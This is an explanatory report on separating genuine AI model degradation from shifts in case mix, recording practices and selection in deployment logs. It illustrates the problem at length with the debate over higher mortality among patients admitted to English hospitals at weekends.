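# Telling real AI performance degradation apart from case-mix shifts in deployment data

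## What a worse period in the logs can mean

The log of a deployed AI system records the cases it handled, what it produced for each and, often much later, how each one turned out. A case may be a patient whose risk a hospital's model predicts, or a request sent to a large language model. Operators who track the failure rate in such a log commonly find that some weeks, days or hours look worse than others. The cause may be degradation, which means worse performance on the same cases. It may also be a change in case mix, which means the types, difficulty and severity of the cases that reach the system in a period. Severity is how likely a case was to end badly before the system handled it. Hospitals faced this problem before AI. Patients admitted at weekends die more often than those admitted on weekdays, and researchers have long disputed whether the care or the patients account for the difference.

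A period's failure rate is an average over the cases that arrived in it. Hard cases fail more often than easy ones, so the average rises when their share rises, even if the system hasn't changed. The average can also stay level or fall while the system gets worse on every kind of case, if the share of hard cases falls enough. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that average metrics can mask degradation in particular groups of patients. They want hospitals to test separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has.

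### Four explanations

Four things can make the average worse, and nothing prevents them from happening in the same week.

A worse period may mean that different cases arrived. Such case-mix shifts include changes in patients' age or income, in how common and how severe a disease is, and in which patients reach a clinic (Butler, Riley and colleagues, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, 2026). A model developed on hospital patients may misjudge risk in general practice, because family doctors see people earlier in a disease and before referral has filtered them.

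The system may have changed. Someone may have updated the model, altered a setting or moved the service to other machines. This is the one cause that engineers may be able to fix by going back to the earlier version.

The way data is recorded may have changed even though the cases themselves did not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which subscribers of a music streaming service will stop paying. One of its inputs is each subscriber's recent activity. If this figure falls over the course of the log, subscribers may have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave. Or mismatched identifiers may have kept the software from linking some users to their activity, so that it filled in zeros for people who are as active as ever and no more likely to leave. The inputs in the log can look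 the same in both cases.

Labels and outcomes have the same weakness. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. They also describe the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in cancer care, where a more sensitive test moves patients from one disease stage to another without any change in their health. Something similar happens in an AI log when a sorting rule starts to classify the easiest hard requests as simple. The failure rate rises among hard requests because the easiest ones have been removed. It also rises among simple requests if the reclassified ones fail more often than those already there.

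Finally, the people around the system may have acted differently. A colleague who catches mistakes from Monday to Friday may be off on Saturday. People also act on the system's predictions, which can change the outcomes it predicted. This effect is called performativity. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If staff respond to an alarm with fluids or drugs and the pressure never drops, the log alone doesn't show whether the alarm was wrong or the treatment worked. Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out that, as a result, a more effective system will appear to degrade faster.

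### Frozen models and served models

How a system can change depends on how the model is delivered to its users. A frozen model keeps the same parameters and software, so its performance can worsen only when conditions outside it change. Many clinical models are frozen. In 2022, according to Feng, Phillips and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration required that algorithms stay unmodified after approval.

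A worse period in the logs can mean that the model's performance has declined. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) review several measurements of such declines. One study used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland to follow models that predict death in hospital. It found that they could stay effective for over a year after training but declined gradually. Another study followed seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from actual injury rates. Guan and colleagues list this drift under "model-driven" causes, which is confusing because they trace it to changes in event rates and in the link between predictors and outcomes, both of which lie outside the model.

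A provider can change a served model without changing its name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) list the layers that can change: the weights (the learned parameters), standing instructions, retrieval of documents, misuse filters, settings, hardware and serving software. The serving path is the software, settings and hardware through which a request reaches the model. To see how often it changes, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one unchanging prompt from one account to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. They collected 69,600 of the identifiers that OpenAI attaches to responses to mark the backend configuration. The name with the fewest different identifiers, a dated snapshot from May 2024, returned 37, and the name with the most returned 223. No single identifier accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses.

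A new identifier doesn't show that answers got worse, and OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field means. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer models, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its first piece of output. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes were in models whose weights are public. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 identifiers. The two studies covered different periods, and Chauvin and colleagues' rule flags only large jumps. Still, the two results suggest that a backend can change often without changing the outputs much. Neither study measured whether answers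 got worse.

Server load can also change a model's outputs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains why the same prompt can produce different outputs when servers process requests in batches. The size of the batch alters the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. Batch size depends on other people's traffic, so outputs on a quiet Sunday can differ from those on a busy Tuesday even without an update. But this gives no reason to expect worse outputs on one day than on the other.

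### A worked example

Suppose a service receives only simple and hard requests. On weekdays, 80% of requests are simple and 20% are hard, and the failure rates are 2% for simple requests and 12% for hard ones. At weekends, 60% are simple and 40% are hard, and the failure rates are 2.5% and 13%. The counts for a thousand requests in each period are as follows.

| | Weekday requests | Weekday failures | Weekend requests | Weekend failures |
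|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 800 | 16 | 600 | 15 |
| Hard | 200 | 24 | 400 | 52 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 1,000 | 67 (6.7%) |

Standardisation splits the gap of 2.7 percentage points by recalculating one period's average with another period's case mix. At the weekday failure rates, the weekend requests would have produced 12 failures (2% of 600) plus 48 (12% of 400), which is 60 failures, or 6.0%. So 2.0 points of the gap come from mix, and the remaining 0.7 from worse performance within the two kinds of request.

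The method goes back to a dispute about public health, which Keiding and Clayton (2014) describe in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*. In December 1843, Chadwick proposed to the Statistical Society of London that it compare districts by average age at death. A few weeks later Neison, an actuary, replied that no two districts have the same age distribution, and recalculated the figures as if each district had the age distribution of the metropolis.

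The steps can also be taken in the other order. Applying the weekend failure rates to the weekday requests gives 20 failures among the 800 simple requests (2.5%) and 26 among the 200 hard ones (13%), for a total of 46, or 4.6%. This time performance accounts for 0.6 points and mix for 2.1. Both calculations are correct. The failure rate rose by half a point on simple requests and by a full point on hard ones, so the decline in performance adds more failures when more of the requests are hard. The weekend moves 20% of the traffic from simple to hard requests, and 20% of that half-point difference is 0.1 points. This 0.1 exists only because mix and performance changed together, and the calculation assigns it to whichever change comes last. If both failure rates had risen by the same amount, the order would not matter.

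In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa avoided the choice by standardising to the average of the two populations. Here, her method attributes 2.05 points to mix and 0.65 to performance, but using the average is a convention. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that Kitagawa's split and several like it in economics and biology are all the product rule of calculus applied to finite changes. The algebra holds whatever the causes were, and the split becomes a causal claim only when someone states what stays fixed in the comparison and why.

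A shift in case mix can also hide real degradation. If 90% of weekend requests were simple and the weekend failure rate for each kind of request stayed the same, the average weekend failure rate would be 3.55%, lower than the weekday average even though the service was worse on both kinds of request.

The 0.7 points attributed to performance are what remains after accounting for the mix of simple and hard requests, so they include the effect of anything that split leaves out, such as request length. Suppose short simple requests always fail 1% of the time and long simple ones 6%, while short hard requests always fail 10% of the time and long hard ones 20%. On weekdays, 20% of each kind is long, so the overall failure rates are 2% for simple requests and 12% for hard ones. At weekends, 30% of each kind is long, and the rates rise to 2.5% and 13%. These are the same figures as in the table,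 even though the system has not degraded.

Real data have produced such reversals. Keiding and Clayton reprint a calculation on the deaths of doctors that the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard published in 1882. At national death rates, 301 doctors would have been expected to die, but 341 did, so the profession looked unhealthy. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and the doctors looked healthy. He advised dividing the data further until the result stopped changing. This is sound advice, but it can only be applied to features that were recorded.

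Standardisation also doesn't help if the recorded features are wrong. Leest and colleagues tested this by estimating the streaming model's F1-score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. They used importance weighting, a method related to standardisation that reweights old cases with known outcomes to resemble the current ones. When they simulated a real drop in activity, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When they set the activity figures to zero for a random half of the records, as a broken data join would, it was off by 0.16, while assuming that nothing had changed gave an error of 0.09. Many of the users with false zeros were active, but the method treated them like the inactive users in the old data.

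A worse period can also be due to chance. With the weekday failure rates and the weekend mix, a thousand requests would produce 60 failures on average, but the count would typically vary by about seven in either direction, so the seven extra failures in the table could be luck. With a hundred thousand requests, the excess would be 700 and the typical variation about 73, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

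### The terms, and the causal question

Difficulty is a confounder in the example because it differs between the periods and also affects failure, so in a plain comparison its effect looks like an effect of the period. Risk adjustment means comparing outcomes after allowing for recorded differences between cases. Standardising over two kinds of request is about the simplest form; with many features, analysts usually fit a statistical model. They often report the result as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds ratio for weekend against weekday failures is 1.72 before adjustment, but only 1.26 among simple requests and 1.10 among hard ones.

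Selection determines which cases enter the data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of skin cancer. Doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so biopsy results do not represent skin lesions in general. The selection rule affects what changes in the data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) contrasts two rules for tumour scans. If researchers discard noisy images, the mix of images changes, but a given image still implies the same tumour size. If inclusion depends on tumour size in a way the image does not capture, the link between image and size changes too.

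This report takes two further terms from Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*. A covariate shift is a change in the distribution of recorded case features between periods, such as the rise in hard requests from 20% to 40%. An outcome shift is a change in how outcomes depend on those features, such as the rise in failures among hard requests from 12% to 13%. A change in the cases can appear as either kind of shift, so an outcome shift does not necessarily mean degradation. In the example with long requests, an unrecorded change in the cases appeared as an outcome shift. The broken join also appeared as an outcome shift, because a recorded zero no longer implied the same risk of leaving. Dolin and colleagues list altered data collection as an example of covariate shift, with the link to outcomes unchanged. Leest and colleagues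 are more convincing on this point, because a change in how something is measured will often change what a recorded value implies.

A causal diagram separates these routes. Butler and colleagues draw a square for whatever distinguishes one setting from another, with arrows to each thing it can alter. Here the square is the time period, and its arrows run to the cases that arrive, how the system runs, what the people around the system do, and how all of this is recorded. The cases, the system and the people each have an arrow to the true outcome. The true features of the cases and the true outcome feed the record, which is all the analyst sees, and selection determines which cases enter the log. Arriving traffic also affects how the system runs, through batching, and the system's output affects what people do. No arrow runs straight from the period to the outcome, so a Saturday, for example,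 can cause failures only through one of these routes.

The causal question is whether these same cases would have fared better in the other period. Asking it amounts to removing the arrow from period to cases and keeping the other arrows. The two orders of calculation answer it for different cases. The 6.0% figure is an estimate of how the weekend's requests would have done on a weekday, and 4.6% is an estimate of how the weekday's requests would have done at a weekend. Both estimates depend on an assumption that Keiding and Clayton call conditional exchangeability, which means that within each recorded kind, the cases of the two periods would have run the same risk under the same conditions. Even a firm yes would not show that the model caused the difference, since the missing weekend colleague would have the same effect. To attribute the difference to the system alone, an analyst must also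 hold people's behaviour and the recording fixed.

Replay means running a stored request to a language model again on another day or another version, so the cases stay the same. This is impossible with hospital patients, who cannot be admitted on both a Saturday and a Tuesday with the same illness at the same stage. Chauvin and colleagues used replay on a small scale by sending the same letter every hour, so a shift in case mix could not explain the changes they found. A single letter is enough to detect that a service has changed, but finding out whether it now fails more often takes requests like those its users send.

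## Weekend hospital deaths and the staffing explanation

The same admission cannot happen on both a weekday and a weekend, so research on weekend deaths has to compare different patients. In *Mortality among patients admitted to hospitals on weekends as compared with weekdays*, Bell and Redelmeier (2001) studied nearly 3.8 million emergency admissions in Ontario, Canada, between 1988 and 1997. They named in advance three conditions for which they expected lower weekend staffing to increase deaths: ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm (a burst in the body's main artery), acute epiglottitis (a swelling that can block the windpipe) and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs).

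They also named three control conditions in which staffing should matter less. Lipsky gives their reasons in a commentary with the same title. Heart attack patients spend most of their stay in critical care, where staffing hardly varies. Doctors had little effective treatment for bleeding in the brain. Surgeons sometimes repair broken hips sooner on weekends than on weekdays.

Among patients with a ruptured aneurysm, 42% of those admitted at weekends died in hospital, against 36% of those admitted on weekdays. The figures were 13% and 11% for pulmonary embolism, and 1.7% and 0.3% for epiglottitis. All three differences remained after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, and there was no significant difference for the control conditions. If weekend patients were generally sicker, the control conditions should also have had higher weekend death rates. This gives the staffing explanation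 some support, although weekend patients may still have been sicker in the three test conditions alone.

Bell and Redelmeier then searched the 100 conditions that caused the most deaths. Weekend mortality was significantly higher for 23 of them and significantly lower for none. Marang-van de Mheen and Vincent, in *Moving beyond the weekend effect*, point out that most later researchers copied this broad search rather than the targeted test. Those researchers compared all deaths first and speculated about causes afterwards, which partly explains why dozens of studies settled so little.

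### From a research finding to a policy

The English evidence came from national hospital records. The UK government's *Research into 'the weekend effect' on patient outcomes and mortality* (2015) lists the main studies. In 2010, Aylin and colleagues examined emergency admissions from 2005–06 and found that 5.2% of patients admitted at weekends died, against 4.9% of those admitted on weekdays. After adjustment, the weekend risk was 10% higher. In 2012, Freemantle and colleagues examined all types of admission and found that the risk of death within 30 days was 11% higher for Saturday admissions and 16% higher for Sunday admissions than for Wednesday admissions.

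Freemantle, Ray and colleagues (2015), in *Increased mortality associated with weekend hospital admission*, repeated the analysis on 14.8 million admissions from 2013–14. Excess mortality was 10% for Saturday admissions, 15% for Sunday, 5% for Monday and 2% for Friday. They calculated that about 11,000 more people a year die after admission on these four days than after admission on the other three. They wrote that to assume these deaths were avoidable "would be rash and misleading".

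Ministers had already made that assumption about a different number. In the UK government's *Improving the safety culture in the NHS*, the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said that around 6,000 people died each year because the NHS lacked "a proper 7-day service". He blamed a 2003–04 contract that let consultants (senior hospital specialists) opt out of weekend work. On BBC radio in July 2015 he called the lack of senior consultant cover at weekends "one of the critical points". According to McKee (2015), in *Is the UK government right that seven day working…*, it later emerged that only one of more than 4,000 consultants had opted out. The fact-checking charity Full Fact complained, in *Evidence for 6,000 weekend deaths published*, that the source for the 6,000 figure was unpublished when Hunt used it.

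By October the government was more careful in its own list of evidence. It named staff availability as one of several potential causes and conceded that nobody knew how many deaths were avoidable, but argued that this was no reason to wait. NHS England, which runs England's health service, had published ten standards for seven-day care in 2013, and six of them required consultants or other senior doctors to direct or deliver the care. Aldridge, Bion and colleagues (2016), in *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England*, cite an estimate of £1.07 billion to £1.43 billion for implementing seven-day services.

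### How the risk adjustment works

Most of these findings come from logistic regression or a close relative of it. A logistic model gives each patient a predicted probability of death, p, built up from parts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + day of admission + diagnosis + other illnesses + age + sex + deprivation + hospital

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death. Software calculates the values of the parts that make the model fit the recorded deaths and survivals as closely as possible. Because the parts add up on a logarithmic scale, converting one back from the logarithm gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds. The factor for Sunday is the adjusted odds ratio for Sunday.

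Aldridge and colleagues fitted a model of this sort to adult emergency admissions in 2013–14. They entered age as a smooth curve, since risk doesn't rise by the same amount with each year of age, and other illnesses as a standard weighted score of chronic diseases. Relative to Wednesday, the odds ratio for death was 1.09 for Saturday and 1.13 for Sunday, while the other weekdays lay between 1.00 and 1.02. To get a single weekend figure, they averaged the two weekend values on the logarithmic scale and subtracted the average of the five weekday values, which gave an odds ratio of 1.10. At that ratio, a 5% risk of death on a weekday becomes about 5.5% at a weekend, and a 40% risk becomes about 42%.

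The model can adjust only for what hospitals routinely record for administrative purposes. It cannot distinguish two patients of the same age with pneumonia and diabetes, even if one walked in and the other arrived barely conscious. Freemantle and colleagues, who used a survival model that also follows patients after discharge, reported a C statistic of 0.92 for their risk factors. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who died and one who survived, the model gives the one who died a higher predicted risk 92% of the time. The figure is high partly because many such pairs are easy to rank, such as a frail emergency patient and a healthy person in for a planned procedure. It provides little evidence about whether weekend and weekday patients with the same predicted risk are equally ill.

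A small difference in unrecorded severity is enough to produce an effect of this size. Suppose that among weekday patients with similar records, 10% are severely ill and have a 20% risk of death, while the rest have a 4% risk. Their average risk is 5.6%. If 13% of the matching weekend patients are severely ill, the average rises to 6.1% and the odds ratio is 1.09, even though care is the same every day.

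### Testing the staffing explanation

If a shortage of specialists causes the extra deaths, hospitals with the largest weekend shortage should have the largest weekend effect. Epidemiologists call this a dose-response test. Nobody could run it in 2015 because there was no objective measure of specialist availability, according to Bion, Aldridge and Beet (2021) in *Increasing specialist intensity at weekends to improve outcomes*. Their project, High-intensity Specialist Led Acute Care (HiSLAC), aimed to produce such a measure.

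The team surveyed specialists at 115 of the 141 English hospital trusts that take unselected emergencies. A trust is an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. They asked each specialist how many hours they had spent caring for emergency patients between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. on Sunday 15 June 2014 and on Wednesday 18 June. They chose June because it has no public holidays in England and no winter pressure. Of 34,350 specialists, 15,537 (45%) replied. The team added up the hours in each trust, scaled them up to account for the specialists who hadn't replied, and divided by the usual number of emergency admissions for that day of the week. They called the result specialist intensity, measured in hours per ten admissions.

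Of the specialists who replied, 11% had cared for emergency patients on the Sunday, compared with 42% on the Wednesday. Those working on Sunday partly offset this by spending longer with these patients, an average of 5.7 hours against 4.0. In the median trust, Sunday's intensity was 48% of Wednesday's. It was lower on Sunday in every trust, and below 70% of Wednesday's level in nine in ten. Ministers were therefore right that patients admitted at weekends got much less specialist time.

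The weekend effect also varied between trusts. The adjusted odds ratio ranged from 0.81 to 1.34 and was above 1 in 96 of the 115 trusts. This variation was almost unrelated to staffing. Aldridge and colleagues report a correlation of −0.042 (p = 0.654) between the trusts' Sunday-to-Wednesday intensity ratios and their weekend odds ratios. The final report by Bion and colleagues gives −0.015 for the same year, with a surplus weekend risk of 9% instead of 10%. If staffing had a clear effect, the correlation would be strongly negative, because trusts with better Sunday cover would have fewer surplus deaths. Even using the larger estimate, differences in staffing account for less than 0.2% of the variation in the weekend effect.

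The design compares each trust with itself, so a trust that serves a poor district or codes its diagnoses generously does not distort the result, as long as it does so equally on weekdays and weekends.

### How much a correlation near zero can rule out

With 115 trusts, a measured correlation of −0.042 is compatible with true values between about −0.22 and 0.14. This range rules out a strong relationship between the two quantities as HiSLAC measured them, but a strong relationship between actual staffing and actual harm could still exist if the measurements were poor.

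The survey used one Sunday and one Wednesday to represent a whole year, and doctors estimated their own hours from memory. Response rates among specialists ranged from 16% to 79% across trusts. The response rate cancels out of the Sunday-to-Wednesday ratio only if doctors who worked on the Sunday were as likely to reply as those who worked on the Wednesday. Bion and colleagues argue that it does cancel, but doctors who had given up a Sunday may have been keener to report it. Aldridge and colleagues checked for this bias and found that trusts with lower response rates had a slightly larger share of respondents at work on the Sunday (a correlation of −0.184, p = 0.049), with no such pattern for the Wednesday. They judged the bias small and probably similar across trusts. They also asked clinical directors for separate estimates of specialist hours, which agreed only moderately with the survey,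 with correlations of 0.41 for Wednesday and 0.48 for Sunday.

Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. If error made up half of the variation in the staffing ratios and 70% of the variation in the weekend odds ratios, a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as about −0.19. HiSLAC's first-year result does not rule that out. These percentages are illustrative because the true ones are unknown, but neither seems unreasonable for a two-day survey and a mortality effect of around 10%.

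Even with better measurement, the data would contain no example of the policy's goal, because no trust staffed its Sundays like its Wednesdays. Aldridge and colleagues accept that a benefit might appear only when weekend staffing is close to weekday levels. Trusts that expect sicker patients at weekends may also roster more specialists, which would hide any benefit from the specialists. And if all hospitals lack the same thing on a Sunday, such as prompt scans or enough experienced nurses, comparing them by specialist staffing won't reveal it. The test is evidence against the ministers' confident claim that a shortage of consultants was the main problem, but it is much weaker evidence that weekend care was as good as weekday care.

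### Five years of follow-up

HiSLAC repeated its survey every June until 2018, while hospitals were introducing the seven-day standards. Sunday's specialist intensity rose from 48% of Wednesday's in 2013–14 to 55% in 2017–18. Bion and colleagues found that about half of this increase came from admissions, which had grown faster on Wednesdays than on Sundays. Specialist time per admission rose only slightly on Sundays and fell markedly on Wednesdays. The adjusted weekend effect on mortality did not change significantly over the five years (p = 0.197), and its correlation with the staffing ratio was 0.077.

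The raw figures also gave a false alarm in the last year, 2017–18, when they suggested that weekend care was getting worse despite the new policy. The share of weekend patients who died within 30 days of admission rose from 5.8% to 6.06%, and the unadjusted ratio of weekend to weekday mortality rose from 1.08 to 1.15. Adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics removed the rise completely, and Bion and colleagues attribute it to case mix. They are probably right, though the calculation alone doesn't prove it. If hospitals had begun to record weekend patients' illnesses more fully, predicted deaths would also have risen and the adjusted ratio would have stayed level.

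Gan, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Do expanded seven-day NHS services improve clinical outcomes?*, found that trusts that had reorganised around seven-day working did no better on average than other trusts, in either level or trend. They suggest that a trust that pays for weekend cover out of an unchanged budget may make its weekday care worse, which would explain the result without any change in case mix. The result therefore counts against the policy as hospitals carried it out, but less clearly against the idea that more staff would help.

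### Judging the care itself

Mortality is an indirect measure of care quality. In *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*, Bion, Aldridge and colleagues (2020) had 79 senior doctors read case notes for errors in the first seven days of each stay and for any resulting harm. They randomly selected 4,000 emergency admissions from 20 HiSLAC trusts, half with high Sunday staffing and half with low. They split the sample equally between weekends and weekdays and between 2012–13 and 2016–17, and deliberately included patients who survived.

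There were 0.405 errors per weekend admission and 0.411 per weekday admission. After adjustment, the weekend rate was 0.96 times the weekday rate, with a 95% range of 0.86 to 1.07. Overall judgements of quality did not differ either. Nurses and doctors recorded vital signs slightly more completely at weekends. The error rate fell by 22% between the two periods, on weekends and weekdays alike, so the method could detect a change of that size.

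The review may not have been sensitive enough to detect the weekend effect. At a death rate of about 5%, odds that are 10% higher mean about nine extra deaths among the 2,000 weekend admissions in the sample. If one error caused each of those deaths, the reviewers would have found about nine errors on top of the 800 they would have found anyway, and no analysis could tell that difference from chance. Harm from errors was rarer, affecting 49 weekend patients and 54 weekday patients, but the 95% range for its odds ratio extends to 1.38. Resuscitation errors, one of the nine types recorded and a kind that can kill, were 2.6 times as common at weekends, but reviewers found only 38 in all, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

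The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When two of them read the same notes, the reliability of their error counts was 0.026, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averages over 50 records were much more reliable, at 0.57 for errors and 0.85 for overall quality. The reviewers knew the dates, so their opinions about weekends could have influenced them. Marang-van de Mheen and Vincent also note that the review left out surgical patients.

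One result favours the staffing explanation. Trusts with a wider weekend staffing gap also tended to have a wider weekend gap in judged quality (correlation −0.433, p = 0.057). Changes between the two periods showed the same pattern (−0.428, p = 0.060). Both correlations come from only 20 trusts and narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold. Specialists may well improve weekend care, which is compatible with the finding that it was no worse on average, but this would still leave the extra deaths unexplained.

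### The evidence for worse weekend care

If poor weekend care causes deaths, the extra risk should fade soon after the weekend, because someone admitted on a Saturday comes under weekday care within two days. If weekend patients are sicker when they are admitted, the extra risk should last longer. Researchers in New South Wales, Australia, used this difference to separate the two explanations. They linked 3.4 million emergency admissions between 2000 and 2007 to the state's register of deaths. For each of 430 diagnostic groups, they took the probability of dying on each day after a weekend admission and subtracted the same probability for a weekday admission. An early excess that disappears would suggest poor care, a steady excess would suggest sicker patients, and an early peak that falls to a lasting excess would suggest both.

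Sixteen of the 430 groups had a clear weekend effect, and they accounted for 40% of all deaths. At the 1% significance level the researchers used, chance would produce about four false positives, and only half of those would show a higher risk at weekends, so chance is a poor explanation for sixteen. For cardiac arrest and major disturbances of heart rhythm, most of the extra deaths came within 24 hours of admission. For pulmonary embolism, one of Bell and Redelmeier's test conditions, the excess was greatest in the first 48 hours and then faded. Leukaemia, lymphoma and one other cancer group showed the steady excess that sicker patients would produce. Stroke, heart failure and kidney failure showed a mixed pattern, as did the sixteen groups taken together.

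Adjustment widened the gap in New South Wales, which Lapointe-Shaw and Bell call surprising in *It's not you, it's me*. The raw death rates were 2.03% for weekend admissions and 1.92% for weekday admissions. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis and other illnesses, they were 2.12% and 1.85%. The gap grew because weekday patients were older and had more recorded illnesses.

The timing test's weak point is its assumption that sicker patients produce a steady excess of deaths. That is plausible for advanced cancer, but someone who arrives in deep shock may die within hours under any care. Unrecorded severity can therefore also produce an early bump, and one would most expect this with cardiac arrest. Poor care can also cause later deaths, as when a diagnosis missed on a Sunday kills the patient ten days later. Freemantle and colleagues offer a partial check from England. When they excluded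 everyone who died within three days, the Sunday excess fell from 15% to 10% and the Saturday excess from 10% to 7%. About two thirds of the effect therefore doesn't depend on early deaths, which fits sicker patients rather better than unsafe care soon after admission.

Freemantle and colleagues also found that patients already in hospital were no more likely to die on a Saturday or Sunday than on a Wednesday. If care were generally neglected at weekends, these patients should have been harmed too. Defenders of the care explanation can reply that new patients depend most on quick decisions by senior doctors, while patients already in hospital mostly have a diagnosis and a plan.

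Studies of single conditions are in some ways stronger evidence, because they can show which step of care went wrong. Aylin's editorial *Making sense of the evidence for the "weekend effect"* reports that stroke patients admitted at weekends were less likely to have a brain scan that day and less likely to receive clot-dissolving drugs. Marang-van de Mheen and Vincent cite a study of one type of heart attack in which delays before treatment explained the higher mortality outside normal hours. *Off-hour admission and mortality in acute type A aortic dissection* covers 25,608 operations in Germany for tears in the wall of the aorta. Patients had similar characteristics all week, but the adjusted odds of death were 20% higher for Saturday admissions than for Monday ones, and 25% higher for Sunday admissions. This study is about as close as the hospital literature comes to comparing the same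 cases on different days, although it includes only patients who lived long enough to have surgery.

Planned operations ought to be a cleaner test than emergencies, since surgeon and patient agree the date in advance. Mohammed, Sidhu and colleagues (2012), in *Weekend admission to hospital has a higher risk of death*, analysed about five million discharges from English hospitals in 2008–09. The weekend odds ratio for death was 1.09 for emergencies and 1.32 for planned admissions, the opposite of what one would expect if the effect came only from sicker emergency patients. Aldridge and colleagues answer that patients admitted for planned care at weekends are an unusual group. For instance, some come in early because they need more preparation for a Monday operation.

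Comparing planned operations on different weekdays avoids most of this problem. Patients who have a planned operation on a Friday, unlike those who have one on a Monday, spend their first two days of recovery in a hospital on weekend staffing. Aylin and his colleagues found a higher risk of death after Friday operations. In the editorial he argues that the mix of patients varies much less among planned weekday procedures, and he reports that less experienced consultants on Fridays did not account for the difference. Of all the evidence for a real effect of care, the Friday finding is the hardest to explain by case mix, though surgeons may schedule riskier cases for the end of the week in ways the records don't show.

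Planned surgery, however, accounts for few of the deaths in the national figures. Chen, Armoiry and colleagues (2019) pooled the published studies in *Magnitude and modifiers of the weekend effect in hospital admissions* and found a 16% higher risk of death for weekend admissions as a whole. They rated this evidence as very low quality and concluded that case mix and the circumstances of admission may largely explain the effect, so its cause may lie in the community, before patients reach the hospital.

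## Who is admitted to hospital at weekends

A study that divides deaths by admissions leaves out patients whom the hospital assessed and sent home. If doctors admit a smaller share of patients at weekends and choose the sickest, the death rate among admitted patients rises even when care is the same all week. Meacock, Anselmi and colleagues (2016), in *Higher mortality rates amongst emergency patients admitted to hospital at weekends*, examined this possibility by studying everyone who came to an accident and emergency (A&E) department, as emergency rooms are called in England.

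Their records cover England's 140 general acute trusts from April 2013 to the end of February 2014, with 12.7 million A&E attendances and 4.7 million emergency admissions. About 3.7 million admissions came through A&E. The other 0.9 million were direct admissions, in which a family doctor or a hospital clinic sent the patient straight to a ward. The table covers deaths in any hospital within 30 days.

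| | Average weekday | Average weekend day | Adjusted odds ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A&E attendances | 37,812 | 38,254 | |
| Deaths after attendance | 388.3 (1.03%) | 378.0 (0.99%) | 1.010 |
| Admissions through A&E | 11,360 | 10,526 | |
| Death rate after admission through A&E | 3.42% | 3.59% | 1.054 |
| Direct admissions | 3,404 | 1,317 | |
| Deaths after direct admission | 80.8 (2.37%) | 35.9 (2.72%) | 1.212 |

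Similar numbers of people came to A&E on weekdays and weekend days, and similar numbers of them died. The adjusted odds ratio for death among everyone who attended has a 95% range of 0.997 to 1.022, which is compatible with no difference. But hospitals admitted 30.0% of attenders on weekdays and 27.5% at weekends, and the odds of admission at weekends were still 5% lower after adjustment. Among people who came through A&E, mortality was clearly higher at weekends only for those who were admitted.

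### How selection raises a death rate

Suppose 1,000 people come to A&E on a Wednesday and another 1,000, equally ill, on a Sunday. The hospital admits 300 of them on Wednesday and 275 on Sunday, and ten people from each day die. The death rate per attender is 1% on both days, but the rate per admission is 3.3% on Wednesday and 3.6% on Sunday, an odds ratio of 1.09. The rate per admission is higher on Sunday even though nobody received worse care, because the 25 extra people sent home would have survived either way and are no longer counted in the denominator.

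Risk adjustment can't correct this if doctors choose patients using information that isn't in the records. Suppose that all 300 patients admitted on Wednesday have the same record: 80 years old, with pneumonia and diabetes. In fact 100 of them are severely ill and have a 10% risk of death, while the other 200 are mildly ill and would survive whether or not they were admitted. On Sunday the hospital admits 100 severely ill patients and 175 mildly ill ones, all with that same record. A model fitted to Wednesday's patients gives each of them a 3.3% risk, so it predicts 9.2 deaths on Sunday. Ten people die, and the excess looks like an effect of the day.

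Among the people who attended, severity did not depend on the day. Among those admitted, 33% were severely ill on Wednesday and 36% on Sunday, so the admission decision created the link between severity and day. This is an outcome shift without degradation, because the same record implies a higher risk on Sunday. If doctors had decided whom to admit using only age or other recorded features, adjusting for those features would have accounted for the shift.

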